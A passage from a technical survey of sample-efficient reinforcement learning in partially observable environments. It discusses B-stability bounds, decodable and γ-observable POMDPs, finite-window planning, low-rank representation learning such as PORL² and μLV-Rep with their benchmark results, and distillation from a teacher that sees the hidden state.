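A small difference between two models' probabilities can make their likelihood ratio infinite. This happens, for example, if a representative assigns probability 0 to an episode that the true model produces one time in a billion. The proof therefore needs an upper bound on the probability of every episode, and these bounds must sum to barely more than 1.

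Zhan and colleagues take the nearest representative and add the same small margin to the probability of every trajectory. There are up to (OA)^H trajectories, so the margin must be below 1/(OA)^H. The logarithm of the resolution needed for the learner's parameters is therefore about H log(OA), or about 444 for 20 steps, four moves and the scanner's 8¹⁰ readings. A second logarithm of the number of histories appears when the proof transfers errors from old policies to new ones.

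This factor is moderate for a sensor with finitely many readings, but for continuous observations O is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Zhan and colleagues' bound on L for linear POMDPs is also loose because it multiplies the lengths of all five feature vectors. On the example floor, with three features for the starting state, the product is 6,912, but the model has only 99 unknown numbers if the matrices are the same at every step.

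*Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* uses a margin that shrinks with the probability. Suppose a trillion readings are equally likely. Adding 0.001 to each probability would increase their sum by a billion, but raising each by 0.1 per cent would increase it by only 0.001. For linear emissions, the proof divides the space of the unknown vector nₕ into small boxes with side ρ. In each box it replaces the probability ⟨nₕ, φ(o, s)⟩ by its largest value over the box. This raises the probability by at most ρ‖φ(o, s)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

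Adding up over all observations gives at most ρR, because the definition requires Σₒ ‖φ(o, s)‖₁ ≤ R, where R is the largest of d_s1, d_s2 and d_o. Along an episode these excesses accumulate roughly in proportion to H, since the probabilities at each step still sum to nearly 1. About (2R/ρ)^d_o boxes are enough for each emission kernel, and the same argument works for the transitions. The result is

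L ≤ C(d_s1·d_s2 + d_o) H log(d_s1·d_s2·d_o·H/ρ)

for a constant C, without S or O. The new transfer argument contains no count of histories either.

The condition on the features keeps log O out of the bound. Zhan and colleagues require only that each entry of a feature vector lies between −1 and 1, so the sum over observations can be as large as O times the number of features. Replacing R with a sum that large would make the bound depend on log O again. If every entry of φ(o, s) is a known distribution over observations times a weight between 0 and 1, the sum is at most d_o and the condition holds automatically.

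### A related condition, and regret in games

Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues released *Optimistic MLE* on the same day in 2022 as *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability*. Their "well-conditioned" PSRs satisfy a bound on the operators similar to B-stability but in a different norm, and a second condition that B-stability does not need. According to the comparison in the B-stability paper, their proof gives a bound of order d_PSR²A⁵|U_A|³H⁴L/(γ⁴ε²), where γ plays the role of α, while the B-stability analysis gives d_PSR A|U_A|²H²L/(γ²ε²) for the same class. With rank 3, four moves, 20 steps, one action sequence and γ = 0.8, the second bound is 480,000 times smaller. *Optimistic MLE* also proves that certain POMDPs with continuous observations belong to both classes.

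All these theorems bound the shortfall of the policies the learner selects, not its regret, because the agent takes random actions while it collects data. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) obtains a policy regret of order √K for a harder problem, where an opponent also acts on the hidden state and adapts to the learner's last m policies. Policy regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy, taking into account how the opponent would have responded to that policy.

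Arora's algorithm plays one optimistic policy for a whole block of episodes. Each block may be up to twice as long as the one before, and it ends early if the data contradict the model behind the policy. The regret is

Õ(H√(Hβ·d_E·K) + mH),

where β is the margin of the likelihood test. The Eluder dimension d_E is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each can still expose a model error that the earlier ones left undetected. A lower bound of order √(d_E·K) matches the dependence on d_E and K.

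Arora assumes that, under every policy, a few consecutive observations reveal any error in the model of the environment, so the agent does not need to take random actions. Chen and colleagues had suggested that a similar condition might restore √K regret in m-step revealing POMDPs. The combination lock violates Arora's assumption because almost every policy leaves the agent in states where all observations look the same.

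## Short observation windows as the state: planning and experiments

There is no known way to run OP-TENET, ETC or CRANE at a useful scale, because each needs the best policy of every candidate model. Finding that policy is PSPACE-complete even for one known POMDP, and Golowich and colleagues point out that the problem remains PSPACE-hard if a constant error in the value is allowed. They also prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy with a short description, so an efficient algorithm could not write one down.

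The textbook methods for planning take exponential time. Solving the Bellman equation over all histories takes time of order (OA)^H, and rounding beliefs to a grid requires a grid whose size is exponential in S. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, the agent can avoid this difficulty by working out the hidden state from its own actions. If transitions are random, one can assume that the last L observations and the actions between them are informative enough for the agent to forget everything earlier. This window can then serve as the state of an ordinary MDP. Practitioners had long used such windows. For example, DQN, which learned to play Atari games, took only the last four observations as its input.

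### Windows that determine the hidden state

A single camera image shows where a robot is but not how fast it is moving, while two successive images show both. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) calls a POMDP L-step decodable if some function, unknown to the learner, computes the hidden state from the last L observations and the L − 1 actions between them, for every history that can occur. A 1-step decodable POMDP is a block MDP.

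In a decodable POMDP, the windows form an MDP because each window determines the hidden state, which together with the action determines the probabilities of the next observation. The next window then drops the oldest entries and adds the new ones. Any tabular algorithm can therefore learn on windows, but there are O^L·A^(L−1) of them, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ for 1,000 observations, four actions and L = 3. At the tabular rate, a 20-step task would then take about 5 × 10¹⁴ episodes to learn a policy whose expected total reward is within 1 of the optimum.

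No method can avoid a factor of A^L in the worst case. A combination lock with L steps is L-step decodable, because the secret code and the agent's actions determine the state, and the decoder may depend on the code. Efroni and colleagues conclude that some decodable POMDPs require on the order of A^L/ε² episodes. They conjectured that the factor O^L is unnecessary. The later bound for decodable POMDPs in *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* has the form they conjectured, A^L times a polynomial in S, A, O and H, but its algorithm must search over models.

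For large or infinite O, Efroni and colleagues give m-GOLF, which learns action values directly. The learner starts with a class of candidate functions on windows that contains Q⋆, and a second class that contains the Bellman update of every candidate. In each round it takes the candidate with the highest initial value among those that fit past data, follows that candidate's greedy policy until shortly before the step under test, and then takes L random actions. The number of rounds is of order

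H² A^L S log N / ε²,

where N measures the size of the second class and the total reward is at most 1. Each round takes H episodes. If the hidden transitions have the linear MDP form with d unknown features, d replaces S and the algorithm stays the same. With three lifts, four moves, L = 3, 20 steps and ε = 0.05, this is about 6 × 10⁸ episodes times log N.

The usual proof for block MDPs fails here. In a block MDP, the future depends on the past only through the current state, so a candidate's average Bellman error is an inner product of two vectors with S entries, one for the policy that collected the data and one for the candidate. With L = 2, the next action also depends on the previous observation, which the earlier policy influenced. The inner product may then need as many entries as there are observations, O, and Efroni and colleagues construct an example in which OLIVE needs on the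 order of O episodes.

A moment-matching policy, which the agent never plays, repairs the proof. Suppose that whenever the robot is in a certain cell and reads "door", its original policy goes left if the previous reading was "wall" and right if it was "door", and that the previous reading was "wall" in 70% of these cases. The moment-matching policy goes left with probability 0.7 in that cell after that reading, whatever came before. An agent could not follow this policy without seeing the cell. But the policy gives every window the same probability as the original does, and its choices depend on nothing older than the window, so the error again splits into vectors with S entries. During learning, the agent takes random actions instead, which introduces the factor A^L.

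m-GOLF needs no POMDP planner, because a candidate's policy just picks the action with the highest value. It still has to find the most optimistic candidate in the whole class, and no efficient method for that exists in general.

### Sensors that never settle the state

Decodability fails for the robot in one of two rooms whose sensor is wrong with probability 0.1, since no number of readings makes the robot certain. Golowich and colleagues use a weaker property. A POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step, any two beliefs b and b′ satisfy

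‖𝕆b − 𝕆b′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁.

An α-revealing POMDP is γ-observable with γ = α, and for the two rooms γ = 1 − 2q. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. This γ is at most 1 and is small for a poor sensor, so the γ in OP-TENET's bound corresponds to 1/γ here.

In an observable POMDP, the starting belief gradually loses its influence on the current belief. Suppose the robot stays in its room, and an agent that remembers old readings assigns probability 0.99 to the left room, while an agent with a shorter memory assigns 0.9. A new reading of "left" moves these beliefs to 0.999 and 0.988. A reading of "right" moves them to 0.92 and 0.5, which widens the gap. But "right" has a probability of only 0.108 under the first agent's belief, so the average gap falls from 0.09 to 0.055.

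To prove this in general, let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the approximate belief, which measures how far apart they are. A transition cannot increase D. A reading lowers D on average by exactly the divergence between the two predicted distributions of readings. By observability, that divergence is at least γ²‖b − b′‖₁²/2. But ‖b − b′‖₁ can be as small as order D, so the guaranteed drop is only about γ²D² per step, and D shrinks like 1/(γ²t) after t steps. Bringing D down to 0.0025 would take about 400/γ² steps, far more than a 20-step episode has.

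Golowich and colleagues obtain an exponential rate from the fluctuations in D. They show that either a stronger inequality holds between the distance and D, or D after the reading varies between readings by a fraction of order γ. The mean of the square root of a fluctuating quantity is smaller than the square root of its mean, so √D falls by a constant factor on average. A related argument with a different divergence gives their main bound. If the agent starts from the uniform belief and updates it with the last t actions and observations, the expected distance from the true belief is at most S(1 − γ⁴)^t.

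The window length follows from this bound. A distance of η is guaranteed after t ≈ log(S/η)/γ⁴ steps. Belief errors of size η at each of H steps change the value of a policy by at most about ηH², so η must be about ε/H². The window then has a length of order

L ≈ log(SH/ε)/γ⁴.

Their follow-up, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), states the requirement as the smaller of two expressions, one with γ⁴ and one with γ² and an additional logarithm. For 100 cells, 20 steps and a shortfall of 1, and with all constants set to 1, they give these lengths:

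| γ | Length from the γ⁴ bound | Length from the γ² bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 170 | 319 |
| 0.2 | 6,600 | 2,000 |

Every window listed is longer than the episode, so the theorem does not shorten the history this robot needs. It helps in long tasks, because the window length L grows only logarithmically with the episode length H. With 1,000 steps per episode, γ = 0.8 and the same relative accuracy, the window is 35 steps long.

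A planner can then run value iteration over windows, using the approximate belief computed from each window, in time about H(OA)^L. This is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows like a logarithm of the problem size. With 1,000 readings, four moves and windows of 35 steps, there are still about 10¹²⁶ windows, compared with 10³⁶⁰⁰ histories. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic puzzles take exponential time, Golowich and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time planner exists even for constant γ, and that the exponent must grow at least like 1/γ. They also prove that the condition must cover mixtures of states, because it isn't enough for every pair of states to have clearly different observation distributions.

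The follow-up paper uses the same windows to learn an unknown tabular POMDP without a planning oracle, in quasi-polynomial time and samples. Its bounds still contain powers of O.

### Low rank keeps the number of windows out of the bound

The factor (OA)^L arises because a tabular learner treats every window separately. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning with Tractable Planning in Low-Rank POMDP*, assume that the hidden transitions have rank d, which gives windows a shared structure. (From here on, N is the number of candidate models.) In the decodable case, the probability of the next hidden state s′ after window z and action a is φ(z, a)ᵀω(s′), so

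P(o′ | z, a) = φ(z, a)ᵀ μ(o′),  where μ(o′) = Σₛ′ ω(s′) 𝕆(o′ | s′).

On the floor with three lifts, φ(z, a) gives the probability of each lift given the last L readings and moves, so three numbers describe each window, however many windows there are. The learner knows neither factor and starts from a class of models that contains the true one. The condition is slightly weaker than decodability, because the window only has to determine the distribution of the next hidden state.

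Their algorithm, PORL², repeats four operations:

1. For every step h, the agent plays two episodes. In one it follows the current policy until L steps before h and then acts at random, and in the other it switches to random actions 2L steps before h.
2. The learner fits the model by maximum likelihood to all recorded windows and next observations.
3. It computes an elliptical bonus from the learned features φ̂(z, a), as REP-UCB does.
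4. It plans backwards over windows in the fitted model, with the bonus added to the reward.

REP-UCB's proof bounds an error at one step by features one step earlier. That is not enough here, because the policy's latest actions depend on readings from the whole window. Guo and colleagues go back L steps instead and use the moment-matching policy to cut the dependence on anything older. Each use of this step brings in a factor of A^L where REP-UCB had A. For decodable POMDPs, the number of episodes is of order

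H⁵ A^(2L) d⁴ log(dN) / ε².

This is REP-UCB's bound with A^L in place of A. For d = 3, L = 3, four moves, 20 steps, log N = 14, a total reward of at most 1 and ε = 0.05, it gives about 6 × 10¹⁵ episodes. The B-stability bound for the same problem is 4 × 10⁸, so the bound for the algorithm that doesn't search over models is about 14 million times larger. It isn't clear how much of that gap comes from the proofs.

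For γ-observable POMDPs the bound has the same form, with L of order γ⁻⁴ log(d/ε₁), where ε₁ is ε divided by powers of H, d and 1/γ and by logarithms. As in the guarantee for short-memory policies, the length does not depend on S. The likelihood step now uses whole histories, since no window determines the state exactly, and an explicit formula converts the fitted hidden-state model into features over windows. Inserting L gives

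A^(2L) = (d/ε₁)^(2C log A/γ⁴)

for some constant C. For a fixed sensor and a fixed number of actions, this is a polynomial in d, H and 1/ε without S or O. Its degree, however, is about 7C for four moves and γ = 0.8, and about 1,700C for γ = 0.2.

Guo and colleagues tested the algorithm on a combination lock with ten actions, two good states, one bad state and noisy high-dimensional observations. At every second step, one of the good states looks the same as the bad one, so the agent needs two consecutive observations. A random policy succeeds with probability 10^(−H), and leaving the good states sometimes earns a small misleading reward. They compared the algorithm with BRIEE, a block MDP algorithm that they modified to take sequences of observations. They published learning curves for a horizon of 7 and listed a single random seed. Their implementation computes values for decoded states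 instead of windows, so the experiment does not test the planner from the theorem.

### Why action values become linear again

The planner in PORL² has a weakness that does not arise in linear MDPs. The next window x′ contains most of the current window x, so in the Bellman equation

Q(x, a) = r + φ(x, a)ᵀ Σₒ′ μ(o′) V(x, a, o′),

the sum on the right depends on x and a. Q is therefore not linear in φ, and d coefficients do not determine it. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Representation with Efficient Planning for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the planner needs an oracle for this sum, or for an integral if observations are continuous. Their method, μLV-Rep (multi-step latent variable representation), avoids it by looking L steps ahead.

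The argument has three steps. First, the window at step h + L contains no reading from the window at step h, so the value L steps later has no direct dependence on the current window. Second, the policy's actions in between do depend on old readings, so Zhang and colleagues replace the policy by its moment-matching version, which depends only on what has happened since the next hidden state. Third, everything that then happens in the next L steps depends on (x, a) only through a latent variable z, such as the lift that the robot takes. This gives

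Q(x, a) = Σ_z p(z | x, a) w(z),

where w(z) is the expected reward after z. If a move leads to the three lifts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards to expect after each are 4, 10 and 1, its value is 2 + 3 + 0.2 = 5.2. (Zhang and colleagues extend the features so that they also represent the immediate reward.) Unlike in a linear MDP, the policy affects both the later rewards in w and the probabilities of the intermediate steps.

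Zhang and colleagues state this for every policy, but moment matching preserves window probabilities only on average over the past. If a policy chooses its next move by the reading before the latest one, two windows that differ in that reading can have the same lift probabilities but different values. The formula is exact for policies that depend only on the current reading and the hidden state inferred from the window. In a POMDP whose windows determine the state, some optimal policy is of this kind, and so are policies computed from accurate features.

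With linear values, evaluating a policy is a least-squares problem. The target is the sum of the next L rewards plus the fitted value L steps later, and gradient descent solves the problem without computing beliefs or integrals. The learner finds p(z | x, a) by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood of future observations, the standard training objective for latent variable models. Because the latent variable is continuous, w has infinitely many values, so the method approximates Q by averaging a neural network's output over samples of z. For a representation of finite dimension d, the bound on the number of rounds is of order C·d³H⁴L·A^(2L) log N/ε², where C limits the size of w. If the dimension is infinite and the features' importance decays exponentially, the bound still scales as 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors.

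### What the benchmark scores test

The main experiment uses Meta-world, a set of 50 simulated tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects. The agent uses windows of three observations, which are 64 × 64 colour images compressed by an autoencoder. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which was also used in the tests of contrastive features, chooses the actions. The baselines are DreamerV2, which learns a recurrent model of the environment, and the Masked World Model, which uses a vision transformer. After a million steps per task, μLV-Rep had a success rate above 90% on 33 tasks. On 41 tasks it was better than the stronger baseline or within 10% of it. It trained at 21.3 steps per second, compared with 8.1 for the Masked World Model.

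A second set of tests uses simulated robots with the velocities removed from the observations. The four baselines are Dreamer, a latent-variable version of actor-critic, SAC on the past four observations, and a neural version of predictive state representations. The scores are means over four seeds after 200,000 steps. The last column gives scores for an earlier single-step version of the method that receives the full state.

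| Task | μLV-Rep | Best of the four baselines | Full observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,596 | 3,012 | 5,558 |
| Humanoid | 807 | 673 | 1,086 |
| Walker | 1,298 | 1,306 | 2,524 |
| Ant | 1,621 | 1,612 | 2,512 |
| Hopper | 1,096 | 819 | 2,205 |
| Cheetah, run | 525 | 602 | 639 |
| Walker, run | 702 | 438 | 724 |
| Hopper, run | 69 | 59 | 73 |
| Humanoid, run | 9.8 | 2.3 | 11.8 |
| Pendulum | 168 | 172 | 167 |

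μLV-Rep has the highest score of the five methods on seven of the ten tasks, though several margins are well within the variation between seeds. The baseline score of 1,612 on Ant looks like a copying error, since the same baseline has exactly the same score and error bar on HalfCheetah. The next best score on Ant is 1,252. Zhang and colleagues write that the method nearly matches full observations in most domains. That holds for the last five tasks, where it reaches 82% or more of the full-observation score, but on the first five it reaches only 50% to 74%.

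These experiments do not verify the linear assumption. As in the tests of contrastive features, the simulators do not have low-rank kernels and the robots' actions are continuous, so the theorem does not apply. The good scores could come from the image encoder, from learning to predict several steps ahead, or from SAC. In an ablation, performance improved as the representation grew from 128 to 512 to 2,048 dimensions, which gives no evidence that d is small.

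In the experiments, both μLV-Rep and DrQ-v2, another method for learning from images, struggled on the control tasks with a window of one image, while a window of three was enough. This fits the idea that a few frames reveal the velocities, but it isn't proof, because an agent can do well without knowing its state exactly.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) tested decodability more directly in *To Distill or Decide?*. They trained networks to predict the hidden state from images on three simulated walking and running tasks. Some error remained, especially early in the episode, so exact decodability is probably too strong an assumption for such tasks, although a better network might have reduced the error.

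### When the windows or the features are only approximate

Two recent analyses drop some of these assumptions. Kara (2025), in *Learning POMDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Finite Memory*, uses fixed features of the window that need not represent the values exactly. For a given policy, a single run of data is enough to learn the best linear fit if the process settles into a stable long-run pattern. The error then comes from forgetting the older history and from the features. With costs of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a forgetting error of 0.01 in every belief gives a bound of 0.01/0.05² = 4 on the value error, while the largest possible total discounted cost is 20.

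Learning optimal values is harder because the fit weights windows by how often the exploring policy visits them, while the maximum in the Bellman equation refers to the greedy policy, so repeated updates may not converge. Kara therefore needs a further condition on the exploration policy, but can relax it if the costs and dynamics are exactly linear or if the features only sort windows into groups. The same two structures made least squares work with visible states, since linear MDPs and tabular problems are both closed under the Bellman update.

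*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) returns to the tabular case. The agent takes random actions in one long run, estimates the transition probabilities between windows by counting, and runs value iteration on the estimated model. The data follow the true POMDP, where the next observation depends on the whole history, so the counts do not come from the MDP that the learner wants to estimate. Jordan and Kamgarpour show that this mismatch shrinks as the window gets longer and that the required run length scales as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier analyses of windows with linear features.

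The constants in the bound are very large. The theorem requires every transition to have probability at least α and every observation to have probability at least β in every state, and the error from the finite window shrinks like (1 − Sαβ)^(L−1). If the robot changes rooms with probability 0.2 and its sensor is wrong with probability 0.1, then Sαβ = 0.04, and reducing the error factor to 0.01 takes a window of L = 114 steps. The run length also includes a factor of 1/β^(2L), which is then 10²²⁸. A more accurate sensor makes β smaller and the bound worse, the opposite of what observability would suggest. Going from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε² therefore improves the rate for a fixed window, but the bound still depends on O because β can be at most 1/O.

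### Learning from a teacher that sees the state

In robotics, learners often train in a simulator that provides the hidden state. This allows a method called distillation, in which the learner trains an expert policy on the true state and then trains a second policy to imitate it from observations alone. Song and colleagues compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning on windows of three frames. They recall that access to hidden states during training removes the factor A^L in decodable POMDPs and allows learning in polynomial time.

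Distillation works well if the belief concentrates on one state, because the student can then guess the state and copy the expert. Song and colleagues prove that if the student samples a state from its belief and takes the expert's action there, its shortfall is at most twice the sum, over the steps, of the average probability that the belief assigns to states other than the most likely one. With a total reward of at most 1 and 20 steps, the shortfall is at most 0.04 if the belief assigns probability 0.999 to the most likely state, but at 0.95 the bound is 2, which is trivial. Direct learning on windows depends instead on how well a window reproduces the belief.

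These errors can be very different. If the robot changes rooms with probability 1/2 at every step, a single reading gives the exact belief, so a window of one loses nothing. But the belief never exceeds 0.9, however long the robot watches, so imitation can remain inaccurate. If the robot stays in its room, the belief approaches certainty and imitation becomes accurate. Song and colleagues find the same pattern in a model with nearly decodable observations. Distillation is competitive when the dynamics are deterministic, but random dynamics can leave an error that more data cannot remove. In their experiments on simulated walkers, distillation became less competitive as they added noise to the motors.

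They also found that the best expert for the target environment is not always the best one to imitate. Training the expert with extra motor noise could make the student better, apparently because the expert's actions then vary more smoothly with the state, so a student that misjudges the state slightly still chooses nearly the right action. Whatever noise is used, imitation cannot teach the student to walk to a door just to find out where it is, because an expert that sees its cell never does this.
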